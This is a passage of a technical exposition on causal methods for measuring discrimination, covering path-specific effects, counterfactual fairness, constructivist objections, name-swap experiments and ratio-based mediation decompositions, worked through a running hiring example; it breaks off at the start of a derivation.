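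Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, applied path-specific effects to records of past decisions. In their example, a bank decides on loans, and there are three paths from race to the decision. Race → loan represents direct discrimination. Race → zip code → loan represents redlining, in which a bank disadvantages people from certain neighborhoods. Race → income → loan represents a difference they consider explainable, because a bank has good reason to refuse large loans to people with low incomes.

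To measure direct discrimination, Zhang and colleagues calculate how much the approval rate for Black applicants would change if the bank treated them as white and nothing else changed. To measure redlining, they calculate the change if Black applicants' zip codes were distributed as they would be for white applicants. An auditor reports discrimination when either effect exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues warn that the effects of two sets of paths may not add up to their combined effect, for the same reason that −0.15 and −0.06 do not add up to −0.16.

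Nabi and Shpitser generalized the approach. They defined discrimination as the presence of an effect along disallowed paths, and left domain experts to decide which paths those are. They also proposed training predictive models so that this effect stays within set limits. In a hiring model, the limits could apply to the path through biased ratings but not to the path through qualifications.

### Cancellation

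Effects along different paths can have opposite signs and offset each other, as women's worse treatment and lower conviction rate did in the conviction example. Pearl cites a textbook example in which a contraceptive pill may cause blood clots directly but also reduces clots indirectly by preventing pregnancies, which cause them too. If the two effects are equally large in a population, women who take the pill have no more clots than other women, even though the pill causes some.

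In the running example, suppose 93% of group 1 were qualified instead of 40%, and the employer kept its original hiring rates. It would hire

0.93 × 0.40 + 0.07 × 0.10 = 0.379

of group 1, compared with 0.38 of group 0. The total effect is −0.001, and the selection-rate ratio is 0.997, so the employer easily passes the four-fifths rule. Yet the direct effect is still 0.28 − 0.38 = −0.10, because it depends on group 0's qualifications and the employer's treatment, neither of which has changed. The indirect effect is 0.379 − 0.28 = +0.099, which almost exactly offsets it. Group 1 applicants have to be much better qualified to get the same share of jobs.

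Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, simulated an even starker case. The observed gap between the groups was below 0.01, but the direct and indirect effects were each about 0.8 in size and in opposite directions. Zhang and Bareinboim call an analysis based on the observed gap alone misleading at best.

Opposite effects can cancel within a single path, even after the total effect is split by path. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup that prefers men among younger applicants and women among older ones, by 20 percentage points in each case. Half of the applicants are young, so the natural direct effect of sex is zero, although the startup uses sex in every decision. A zero direct effect therefore does not prove that decisions ignore sex, and an auditor should also calculate the effect for subgroups.

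### Effects for groups

Natural effects average over the whole population. Zhang and Bareinboim defined versions that average over one group, called the counterfactual direct, indirect and spurious effects. For people who actually belong to group 0, the direct effect is

E[Y(1, M(0)) | X = 0] − E[Y(0) | X = 0],

where X is the person's actual group. At the startup, about 59% of the women are young, so the preference for men among the young affects more of them than the preference for women among the old. Changing only how the startup treats their sex would raise the women's hiring rate by 0.59 × 0.20 − 0.41 × 0.20 = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. The effect that vanished in the population average is visible among the women.

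Conditioning on the group also gives a three-part version of the earlier split of the raw gap into a causal and a spurious part:

E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0] = direct + indirect + spurious,

where

- direct = E[Y(1, M(0)) | X = 0] − E[Y(0) | X = 0]
- indirect = E[Y(1) | X = 0] − E[Y(1, M(0)) | X = 0]
- spurious = E[Y(1) | X = 1] − E[Y(1) | X = 0].

The sum telescopes as before. We start with the observed outcomes of group 0, change the treatment, then the mediators, and finally replace the members of group 0 with those of group 1. The last step compares two sets of people under the same conditions, without changing anyone's attribute, so any difference must come from background characteristics such as age.

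In Zhang and Bareinboim's example, a company hires on education alone in a society where education makes people less religious. As with the employer that ignored convictions, the direct and indirect effects are zero, here those of religion on hiring, and the entire hiring gap between believers and non-believers is spurious.

### Fairness for individuals

An average over a group can still hide people whom a decision harms. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion for individuals: a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Since some factors remain unknown, the formal version compares probabilities. For a person in group x with recorded features f, the probability

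P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, F = f)

must be the same for every group a and every possible decision y. Ŷ is the prediction or decision, X is the person's actual group and F is their recorded features.

Checking the criterion takes three steps, and a small invented model shows how they work. Group 0 is again the baseline, and u and v stand for personal factors that do not depend on group:

years of experience = 6 − 2 × group + u

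interview score = 40 + 5 × years − 8 × group + v.

Consider an applicant from group 1 with 5 years of experience and a score of 62.

1. Infer the personal factors from the data. The model predicts 4 years for group 1, so u = 1. With 5 years it predicts a score of 57, so v = 5.
2. Change the group to 0 in both equations and keep u and v.
3. Recalculate. The applicant would have 7 years of experience and a score of 80.

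If the employer hires everyone who scores at least 75, it rejects this applicant but would have hired them if they had belonged to group 0, so the decision is not counterfactually fair.

This criterion treats every effect of the attribute as unfair, including the two years of experience. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed changing the attribute only along unfair paths. If only the interviewers' 8-point penalty is unfair, the applicant keeps their 5 years of experience and would score 40 + 25 + 5 = 70. The employer would still reject them, so the decision is fair to this applicant by the path-specific criterion. With a cut-off of 65, the decision would be unfair by both criteria. The supplementary material of Kusner and colleagues had already included a similar path-dependent definition, which holds features outside the unfair paths at their observed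 values.

Chiappa and Gillam also proposed making decisions with the corrected score, here 70. They argued that Nabi and Shpitser's method loses information about individuals because it averages over every variable on an unfair path. In this example, that method would ignore the applicant's own interview score, including the 5 points they earned through personal factors. Chiappa and Gillam's correction removes only the 8-point penalty. Chiappa (2019) published a later version under the same title that uses neural networks to infer the personal factors when the relationships are not linear.

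Comparing similar people from different groups cannot replace this calculation. An applicant from group 0 with 5 years of experience has personal factors u = −1, while one from group 1 with the same experience has u = +1. An employer that chose people by u alone would be counterfactually fair, since u does not depend on group, yet it would prefer the applicant from group 1.

Omitting the attribute from the data can also make decisions less fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. People of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them. In a linear model, including race can fix this by letting the model subtract the part of the preference for red cars that comes from race, leaving the part that reflects aggressive driving.

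These criteria differ in which paths carry the change and whose outcomes the analyst examines. *PC-Fairness* (2019) combines both choices in one formula, which takes a set of paths and a set of known facts about the people concerned. Carey and Wu use it to relate existing criteria to one another. The main ones are:

| Measure or criterion | Paths | People |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | all causal paths | whole population |
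| Natural direct effect | attribute → outcome | whole population |
| Counterfactual direct effect | attribute → outcome | members of one group |
| Counterfactual fairness | all causal paths | people with the same group and features |
| Path-specific counterfactual fairness | unfair paths | people with the same group and features |

Answers about a narrower group or a single person depend more on the model. The averages for the hiring example required only hiring rates and a causal graph, but the applicant's score of 70 also required exact equations and a way to infer u and v. Kusner and colleagues did such a calculation with New York police records of 38,609 stops of men in 2014, of which 5,659 led to an arrest. They estimated that there would have been 3,722 arrests if all the men had been white and 6,439 if all had been Black Hispanic. They assumed that a single hidden factor, which they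 called "criminality" and took to be independent of race, accounted for everything else that influenced the police. They presented the model as an illustration and did not claim a solid theoretical basis for it.

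## What it means to change a person's race or sex

The calculations for the hiring example switched applicants between groups as if group membership were a box on the application form. With real people, an analyst has to specify what would change and when. According to the National Academies' *Causal Inference and the Assessment of Racial Discrimination*, researchers who measure discrimination have to ask what would have happened to a nonwhite person if that person had been white. "Had been white" could mean white from birth or only perceived as white by one employer, and the answers can be very different.

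### When the change happens

The employer that interviews its applicants shows how much timing matters. Suppose everyone starts in group 0, so the employer hires 38% of them, and then everyone switches to group 1 at one of three moments:

| Moment of the switch | What the switch comes too late to affect | Hiring rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | Nothing in the graph | 0.22 | −0.16 |
| Just before the interview | Qualifications | 0.28 | −0.10 |
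| Just after the interview | Qualifications and interview rating | 0.34 | −0.04 |

An auditor who reports "the effect of group membership" could mean any of these.

A hypothetical change to someone's race or sex at birth is hard to apply to a dispute about one job. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses a fictional experiment in which someone alters a fetus's genes so that the child will belong to another race. Even if that made sense, the child would have a different life and might never apply for the job. Someone who was turned down last week wants to know whether the employer would have hired them if they had been of another race or sex but had lived the same life.

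A change at birth also leaves out whatever happened earlier. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, analyzed a US survey in which 48.7% of the Black men and 9.6% of the white men had been poor as children. Much of that difference goes back to slavery and Jim Crow, which shaped the parents' circumstances before the men were born. An analyst who changes a child's race at birth but not the family's income therefore treats family income as a confounder, whereas income in adulthood can be a mediator. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* also says that whether socioeconomic position is a confounder or a mediator may depend on when researchers measure it.

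### Manipulability

Some statisticians doubt that race or sex can be a cause. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", and Holland limited causes to things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment. Pearl and others reply that something can be a cause even if practical obstacles prevent an experiment on it.

Weinberger instead argues that the difficulty lies in specifying the experiment. We can describe an experiment on smoking, even though no ethics board would allow it. Researchers would force one of two groups to smoke, and the groups would otherwise be alike on average. With race, it is unclear whether anything could change while a person's other characteristics stayed the same. There is also more than one possible experiment. Researchers might change a person's appearance, how others see that person, or whether the person lives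 in a society with racial disparities. Each would have different results, so an analyst has to name the experiment and argue that it is a suitable test for discrimination.

### Name-swap experiments

One such experiment is easy to run on employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones and the other a name such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

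To choose the first names, the researchers searched Massachusetts birth records for names much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped Jerome, for example, because many people didn't perceive it as a Black name, although it was distinctively Black in the records.

In total they sent 4,870 résumés, half with each kind of name, and counted how many led to a callback for an interview:

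| | White-sounding names | Black-sounding names | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All résumés | 9.65% | 6.45% | −3.20 | 0.67 |
| Stronger résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% | −4.09 | 0.62 |
| Weaker résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% | −2.31 | 0.73 |

Bertrand and Mullainathan report the overall ratio with white-sounding names in the numerator, as 1.50. They estimate that a white-sounding name increased callbacks as much as about eight additional years of experience.

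Because the researchers assigned names at random, résumés with Black-sounding names listed the same education and experience, on average, as the others. The gap therefore can't come from any effect of race on applicants' schooling or earlier jobs, although such effects are part of the total effect of race on hiring. The experiment measures how employers respond to a name on a fixed résumé, which is much closer to a direct effect than to a total one.

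The experiment's overall gap still isn't exactly the natural direct effect, which would average over the qualifications of a real pool of applicants. The researchers chose the mix of résumés, about half stronger and half weaker. If the penalties in the table are accurate, the gap would be 3.7 points in a pool with 80% stronger résumés and 2.7 points in one with 20%. The two penalties differ by 1.8 points, which could easily be chance, since z is only about 1.1. The experiment also stops at the callback, so it doesn't measure how many people would have lost a job or how much pay they would have lost.

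A name can also suggest social class. On average, 61.0% of babies with the Black women's names in the experiment had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 70.2% of all Black baby girls in the Massachusetts records. Employers who cared only about class might have produced part of the gap. If so, names associated with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks than other names of the same race and sex. The correlation was negative in all four groups, though not significantly so, and Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that there was little evidence for the class explanation.

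But if employers did infer class from the names, that inference could either distort the measurement of race's effect or be part of how race affects hiring, depending on what race is.

### The constructivist objection

The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that path-specific analysis gets this wrong from the start. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, take as their main example Pearl's graph of admissions at Berkeley, which has an arrow from sex to admission and a path from sex through choice of department to admission. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

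1. To separate the direct effect from the indirect one, an analyst changes what travels along one path and leaves the other alone. This requires modularity, which means that each arrow represents a mechanism that could change without disturbing the others.
2. The node labeled "sex" must then stand for something that keeps its meaning and its effects whatever happens to the other nodes. Being a woman would have to mean the same thing in a world where women and men chose the same departments.
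3. Some features are part of what a thing is, and don't have this independence. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule does not produce water with one property changed. It produces a hydroxide ion.
4. Sex and race are social categories, and the patterns that the graph shows as their effects help make them what they are. One such pattern is that more men than women apply to mathematics departments, and that people associate mathematics with men.
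5. An analyst who changes these patterns while holding "sex" fixed has therefore changed what sex means. There is no reason to expect the new category to have the same effects, or to think that its direct effect shows whether Berkeley discriminated.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the third step with religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. If the arrows are modular, every Catholic could switch from Sunday Mass to a Saturday service at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means. The claim is about Catholicism as a category, which doesn't change when individual Catholics skip Mass or disagree with the Pope.

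The fourth step is the most contested. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave a full defense of it to other work, and argue instead that anyone who worries about discrimination is already committed to it. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it lacks the particular wrong of sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social significance. If society started steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be more serious. The direct arrow from sex to admission is therefore worrying because of the social pattern around sex, and a calculation that removes this pattern also removes the reason to worry about the arrow.

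If facts about schooling and neighborhood are part of what race is, "the same person, but of another race" has no clear meaning. An analyst who draws causal arrows from race to schooling and neighborhood assumes that they are consequences of race rather than parts of it.

Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) applies the objection to path-specific effects. Jamal, who is Black, has a grade point average (GPA) of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. To decide whether an employer treated him fairly, the analyst has to describe his white counterpart, Greg:

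| Version of Greg | School | GPA |
|---|---|---|
| Only race differs | Same as Jamal's | 3.7 |
| Adjusted for the racial gap in grades at Jamal's school | Same as Jamal's | 3.9 |
| Adjusted for the national gap, and for where white students go | Mostly white school nearby | 3.82 |

An employer that called back everyone with at least 3.8 would reject Jamal and the first Greg but call the other two. The gaps behind the adjustments are equally real, so the analyst can't use facts about causes to decide which Greg to use. The essay concludes that people first judge which outcomes are unfair and then draw a graph to match, so the causal calculation adds little.

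That conclusion seems too strong, because a moral view about grades can determine which paths are unfair without determining how much of a gap they account for. But the choices do matter. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) used credit data to simulate two loan officers whose causal graphs differed by one arrow. Their gaps in approval rates were −0.594 and −0.170, and they disagreed about 21.7% of the individual loans.

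Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had earlier argued that the problem is more than whether race or sex can be manipulated. In her view, calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, and a causal comparison cannot show that an act is discriminatory without an account of what the category is and a moral theory of how to treat people in it.

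A defender of path-specific effects can accept that society constructs race and sex and still dispute the fifth step. The natural direct effect is an average over people, and we can imagine the change happening to one application at a time. Mathematics would still be a male-dominated field if one applicant's form said "female" instead of "male". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that such individual changes are easy to imagine, but reply that a causal graph should describe how categories work in general. Their reply is convincing for changes to a whole population, such as having all women choose departments as men do, but less so for a change to one form, which leaves society as it is.

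### Changing only what the decision-maker perceives

Rubin himself later proposed, with Greiner, that the treatment should be the decision-maker's perception of race rather than race itself. An employer, for example, would believe that the applicant belongs to a different group, while everything that happened before the employer first formed a belief about the applicant's race stays fixed. This fits experiments such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's and the catheterization study. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* also mentions hiding a person's appearance as a way to change perceptions.

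An employer's perception of an applicant's race can't explain the applicant's education, since the education came first. As Weinberger points out, we therefore can't just replace "race" with "perception of race" in a graph that also has an arrow from race to qualifications. In the hiring example, we can define the 10 percentage points that come from unequal treatment in terms of the employer's perception. To define the 6 that come from qualifications, we would also have to model how teachers and earlier employers perceived the applicant.

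Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that even the direct effect is less clear than it looks. They imagine an anthropologist who shows people in a society that believes in witches a woman muttering and waving a stick, sometimes in a pointed hat and sometimes in a flat one, and records whether they scream. The woman's movements are the same each time, but people who see the pointed hat see a witch casting a spell, while the others see a woman talking to herself.

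Their more realistic example is a prosecutor who reads two files, one about a Black man and one about a white man, neither with any prior arrests. If the prosecutor believes that Black men are more likely to be arrested in general, a clean record is surprising for the Black man and expected for the white man. Matching the records has made the men alike in one respect and different in another. The usual notation for the effect of perceived race is

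E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)],

where D is the perceived race, Black (b) or white (w), and X is the record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that x does not mean the same thing to the prosecutor in both terms, and they write bx and wx instead.

This affects how to interpret a null result. Gaebler and colleagues (2022) found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white people at similar rates when their files were similar, and took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that equal charging rates show an absence of discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat equal records equally. Someone who thinks prosecutors should take discriminatory policing into account would expect lower charging rates for Black people than for white people with the same record.

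The name-swap result holds despite this criticism, because changing the name changed the callback rate, whatever the employers were thinking. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they don't dispute the moral conclusions people draw from much of this research, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. They argue that calling the gap discrimination depends on a further premise, in this case that employers should treat identical résumés identically. Most people would accept that for résumés, but it is more controversial for arrest records.

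Weinberger offers a way to keep race in the causal graph. In an ordinary experiment, random assignment cuts a variable off from its usual causes. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns names to job applications. If everyone knew the names were random, a name would carry no information about race, and employers would have no reason to respond to it. The experiment works because employers still treat the name as a sign of race. Weinberger calls this signal manipulation and argues that it is compatible with constructivism, because a socially constructed category need not be identical to the signs by which people detect it. The analyst still has to defend the claim that a particular name signals race, and that defense depends partly on sociology and moral judgment.

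### Splitting the attribute into components

Sen and Wasow (2016) propose treating race as a bundle of components and changing one of them rather than race as a whole. Jackson and VanderWeele mention skin color, other people's perception of it, cultural context and genetic background as features an investigator might divide race into.

Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned addresses as well as names in their experiment. Applicants with addresses in wealthier, whiter or more educated neighborhoods got more callbacks, but a better address helped applicants with Black-sounding names no more than those with white-sounding names. If we count neighborhood as a component of race, the experiment measured the effects of two components separately.

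This approach still requires every cause to be something an experimenter could vary, and it can point to a remedy, such as removing addresses from applications. But it doesn't produce a single effect of race. The effects of separate components add up to an overall effect only if the list is complete and the components don't interact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument also applies. If an address means something different to an employer depending on the applicant's race, an analyst can't treat it as a separate component. The similar benefit for both sets of names suggests that this didn't matter much for callbacks in Boston and Chicago, but it could matter elsewhere.

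### Equalizing the mediators instead

Jackson and VanderWeele avoid the dispute by not treating race as a cause. They ask how much of the gap between groups would remain if a mediator had the same distribution in both. Let G be a value of the mediator drawn at random from its distribution in group 0, and let Y(M = G) be a person's outcome if the mediator took that value. In the simplest case, with no other variables to adjust for,

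remaining gap = E[Y(M = G) | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0]

reduction = E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y(M = G) | X = 1].

In the hiring example, giving group 1 the same qualified share as group 0 would raise its hiring rate from 0.22 to 0.28. The remaining gap is −0.10, and the reduction is −0.06.

These are the same numbers as the natural direct and indirect effects, but they rest on a weaker claim. The natural effects refer to the qualifications each person would have had as a member of the other group. Here, everyone stays in their own group, and members of group 1 receive qualifications at random in group 0's proportions, as they might in a trial of a training program. The analyst still has to assume that no hidden factor affects both qualifications and hiring.

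With confounders, the two approaches can give different numbers. Jackson and VanderWeele studied the wages of Black and white men in their early forties, using test scores from their youth as a measure of education. The average gap in the logarithm of wages was −0.41, which means that Black men earned about 66% as much as white men. The researchers compared four hypothetical interventions:

| What the intervention equalizes | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
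|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood socioeconomic status | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores among men with the same childhood status | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |
| Childhood status and test scores | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores only | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |

The second row is a standard mediation analysis, which starts from −0.30 because it compares only men with similar childhoods. It would raise the scores of poor Black children only to the level of poor white children, which is already low. The last row is Jackson and VanderWeele's proposal, which gives Black men the same overall distribution of scores as white men and leaves their childhoods unchanged.

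For a linear model without interactions, they calculate the last gap as

c + r × (a − b),

where a is the overall gap, b is the gap among men with similar childhoods, c is the gap among men with similar childhoods and scores, and r is the share of childhood status's effect on wages that does not pass through test scores. The rounded figures imply that r is about 0.27, since −0.11 + 0.27 × (−0.41 + 0.30) = −0.14. If r were 0, equalizing scores would do as much as equalizing scores and childhoods together.

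The estimate of −0.14 has a standard error of 0.10, so the remaining gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.34 to slightly above zero. The result also depends on the choice of mediator, since the gap shrank by only 27% when the researchers equalized years of education instead of test scores.

This approach suits a policymaker who is choosing what to change. However, the remaining gap cannot be interpreted as a measure of discrimination, because it includes every difference between the groups that the intervention leaves in place.

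Later studies have extended this idea. *Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2021) covers race and gender together, using a hypothetical intervention that gives Black women levels of abuse drawn at random from the distribution among white men. Ou, He and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to medical spending in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, and treat race as an index of social position. Graetz, Boen and Esposito (2022) have a similar aim in *Structural Racism and Quantitative Causal Inference*, but they keep counterfactual mediation analysis and treat the race variable as part of racism, a social process that affects health over a person's life.

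Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection still has some force, because equalizing a mediator for a whole group may change how others treat that group. They doubt that we could judge whether a practice is discriminatory in this world by knowing the effect of race in a world where Black and white families had equal socioeconomic status. The same worry applies to the hiring rate of 0.28, which assumes that the employer would still hire 40% of qualified and 10% of unqualified members of group 1 after their qualified share rose from 0.4 to 0.6. If the employer hires them less often because it distrusts the credentials of a group in which fewer people are qualified, it might trust those credentials more once it noticed the change, and the hiring rate could rise from 0.28 toward 0.38.

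## Stating pathway effects as ratios

Auditors usually state the total gap as a ratio of hiring rates, which is 0.22 / 0.38 = 0.58 in the running example. They can split this ratio by pathway using the same nested counterfactual rate of 0.28 as before, the rate if the employer treated everyone as group 1 but they had group 0's qualifications. The parts then multiply instead of adding:

direct ratio = E[Y(1, M(0))] / E[Y(0)] = 0.28 / 0.38 = 0.737

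indirect ratio = E[Y(1)] / E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.786

total ratio = 0.737 × 0.786 = 0.579.

The rate of 0.28 is the numerator of one fraction and the denominator of the other, so it cancels. *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) defines the indirect effect on a yes-or-no outcome in the same way. Unequal treatment cuts the hiring rate by 26%, and the difference in qualifications then cuts the remaining rate by 21%.

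The same method works for a longer chain. In the version with interviews, we can switch the final decision to group 1 first, then the interview ratings, then qualifications. The hiring rate falls from 0.38 to 0.34, then to 0.28, then to 0.22. The ratios for the three steps are 0.895, 0.824 and 0.786, and their product is the total ratio, 0.579.

### Why the order matters

Suppose the auditor switches qualifications first. The hiring rate with group 1's qualifications and group 0's treatment is 0.32, so the indirect ratio is 0.32 / 0.38 = 0.842 and the direct ratio is 0.22 / 0.32 = 0.688. Their product is again 0.579.

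| Order of changes | Direct difference | Indirect difference | Direct ratio | Indirect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, then qualifications | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Qualifications, then treatment | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.688 | 0.842 |

The order of the changes affects the ratios but not the differences. Unequal treatment lowers the rate by 10 percentage points in either order, but that is 26% of 0.38 and 31% of 0.32. Whichever change comes second starts from a lower rate, so the same loss is a larger fraction of it. An auditor who applied the 0.80 threshold to the indirect ratio would pass it in one order and fail it in the other.

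Whether order matters on a given scale depends on interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other has already happened. Write r₀₀ = 0.38, r₁₀ = 0.28, r₀₁ = 0.32 and r₁₁ = 0.22, where the first subscript is the group whose treatment applicants get and the second is the group whose qualifications they have. There are two ways to measure interaction:

additive interaction = r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₀₀ = 0

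multiplicative interaction = (r₁₁ × r₀₀) / (r₁₀ × r₀₁) = 0.933.

The order doesn't affect differences when the additive interaction measure is 0, or ratios when the multiplicative interaction measure is 1. This employer lowers everyone's chances by 10 points, so there is no additive interaction.

Another employer might hire group 1 at 80% of group 0's rates, taking 40% of the qualified and 16% of the unqualified. Its direct ratio is 0.80 and its indirect ratio is 0.842, in either order. Here the differences depend on the order, since the direct difference is −0.076 with group 0's qualifications and −0.064 with group 1's.

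No employer can avoid both kinds of interaction if both pathways have an effect. Without additive interaction, r₁₁ equals r₁₀ + r₀₁ − r₀₀. Without multiplicative interaction, it equals r₁₀ × r₀₁ / r₀₀. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

(r₁₀ − r₀₀) × (r₀₁ − r₀₀) = 0,

so one of the two changes must do nothing on its own. An auditor who finds that the order doesn't matter on one scale should therefore expect it to matter on the other.

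Statistical software often labels the effects from the two orders "pure" and "total", names that Doretti, Raggi and Stanghellini (2018), in *Exact parametric causal mediation analysis for a binary outcome*, trace to Robins and Greenland. An effect is "pure" if its change comes first and "total" if its change comes second, in which case it includes any interaction. The pure direct effect therefore goes with the total indirect effect (first row of the table), and the total direct effect with the pure indirect effect (second row).

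An auditor can also report the interaction separately, which avoids having to choose an order. Here the product of the two pure ratios and the interaction is 0.737 × 0.842 × 0.933 = 0.579. But the interaction is hard to explain to an employer or a court, especially here, where it exists only on the ratio scale.

### The share explained

Readers of an audit often want one number for how much of the gap qualifications explain. On the difference scale this share is 0.06 / 0.16 = 37.5%. Ratios multiply, so the usual way to get shares from them is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

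share = log(indirect ratio) / log(total ratio).

Qualifications explain log 0.786 / log 0.579 = 44% of the gap if treatment is switched first, and log 0.842 / log 0.579 = 31% if qualifications are switched first. An employer's lawyer could cite the first figure and a plaintiff's lawyer the second, and both figures would be correctly calculated from the same four rates.

VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, gives another formula, which uses how far each ratio is from 1:

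share = direct × (indirect − 1) / (total − 1).

For the hiring ratios, the formula gives 0.737 × (0.786 − 1) / (0.579 − 1) = 37.5%, the same as on the difference scale. The two results match because the top of the fraction equals (0.22 − 0.28) / 0.38 and the bottom equals (0.22 − 0.38) / 0.38, so the 0.38 cancels and leaves the two differences. The formula requires each ratio to have the baseline group in its denominator and the direct change to come first. If an auditor inverted all the ratios, to 1.36, 1.27 and 1.73, the formula would give 51%.

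Shares make little sense when the two pathways have opposite effects. In the earlier example where 93% of group 1 were qualified, the total effect was −0.001 and the indirect effect was +0.099, so qualifications' share of the gap is −9,900%. The ratios are still easy to interpret, at 0.737 for treatment and 1.354 for qualifications. *Omitting continuous covariates in binary regression models* (2023) treats the share as meaningful when all the effects have the same sign.

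The share is also unstable when the total effect is small, because a slight change in the denominator can change the share a lot. Valeri and VanderWeele (2013), in *Mediation analysis allowing for exposure-mediator interactions and causal interpretation*, left the share out of their software for this reason, although users can calculate it from the output.

### Hiring ratios and rejection ratios

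The employer rejects 62% of applicants if everyone belongs to group 0 and 78% if everyone belongs to group 1. The ratio of rejection rates is 0.78 / 0.62 = 1.26. "Rejected 26% more often" sounds much milder than "hired 42% less often", though both describe the same decisions. The rejection ratio also isn't the reciprocal of the hiring ratio, since that reciprocal is 1.73.

The ratio of rejection rates splits by pathway in the same way, into 0.72 / 0.62 = 1.16 for treatment and 0.78 / 0.72 = 1.08 for qualifications. Qualifications' share of the log ratio changes for rejection, to 35% with treatment switched first and 40% with qualifications switched first, so the order that favors the employer is reversed. VanderWeele's formula still gives 37.5%, because a difference between rejection rates is the difference between hiring rates with the sign changed.

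No single ratio is clearly the right one. A hiring ratio suits a question about access to jobs, and US guidance has made it standard. If an employer accepts nearly everyone, a rejection ratio may describe the harm better, as it did for the physicians who referred most of their patients.

### Odds ratios for pathways

One argument for odds ratios is that they avoid this choice. The odds ratio for hiring is 0.46 and the odds ratio for rejection is 1 / 0.46 = 2.17, so the two carry the same information. Logistic regression, the usual model for a yes-or-no outcome, also produces odds ratios.

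VanderWeele and Vansteelandt proposed odds-ratio versions of the natural effects in 2010. Caubet, L’Espérance and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical evaluation of approximate and exact regression-based causal mediation approaches*, restate the definitions. If odds(p) means p / (1 − p), then for people with confounder values c,

OR direct = odds(P[Y(1, M(0)) = 1 | c]) / odds(P[Y(0, M(0)) = 1 | c])

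OR indirect = odds(P[Y(1, M(1)) = 1 | c]) / odds(P[Y(1, M(0)) = 1 | c]).

The total odds ratio is again the product, because the nested counterfactual odds cancel. In the hiring example, the odds are 0.38 / 0.62 = 0.613, then 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.389, then 0.22 / 0.78 = 0.282:

| | Hiring ratio | Rejection ratio | Odds ratio for hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (treatment first) | 0.74 | 1.16 | 0.63 |
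| Indirect | 0.79 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| Total | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.46 |

In every row, the odds ratio is the hiring ratio divided by the rejection ratio. It combines both changes, so it lies further from 1 than either ratio. Someone who misread the odds ratio of 0.46 as a ratio of hiring rates, as people did with the catheterization result, would think the shortfall was 54% when it was 42%.

Odds ratios also depend on the order. Switching qualifications first gives 0.77 for the indirect effect and 0.60 for the direct effect, and the logarithmic share is 34%. Switching them second gives a logarithmic share of 41%, while VanderWeele's formula gives 32% for the same order. VanderWeele recommends the formula for odds ratios only when the outcome is rare, because odds ratios approximate ratios of probabilities only in that case.

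### The rare-outcome formulas

The definitions involve a nested counterfactual, which an analyst has to compute from regressions. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt worked this out for a continuous mediator, such as a test score. They used two regression models, one for the outcome and one for the mediator:

log odds of Y = θ₀ + θ₁a + θ₂m + θ₃am + θ₄c

average of M = β₀ + β₁a + β₂c.

Here a is the group (0 or 1), m is the mediator and c stands for the confounders. The coefficient θ₃ allows the mediator to matter more in one group than in the other. Around its average, the mediator follows a normal distribution with variance σ². If the outcome is rare, then

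OR direct ≈ exp[θ₁ + θ₃(β₀ + β₂c + θ₂σ²) + ½θ₃²σ²]

OR indirect ≈ exp[β₁(θ₂ + θ₃)].

The derivation has three steps:

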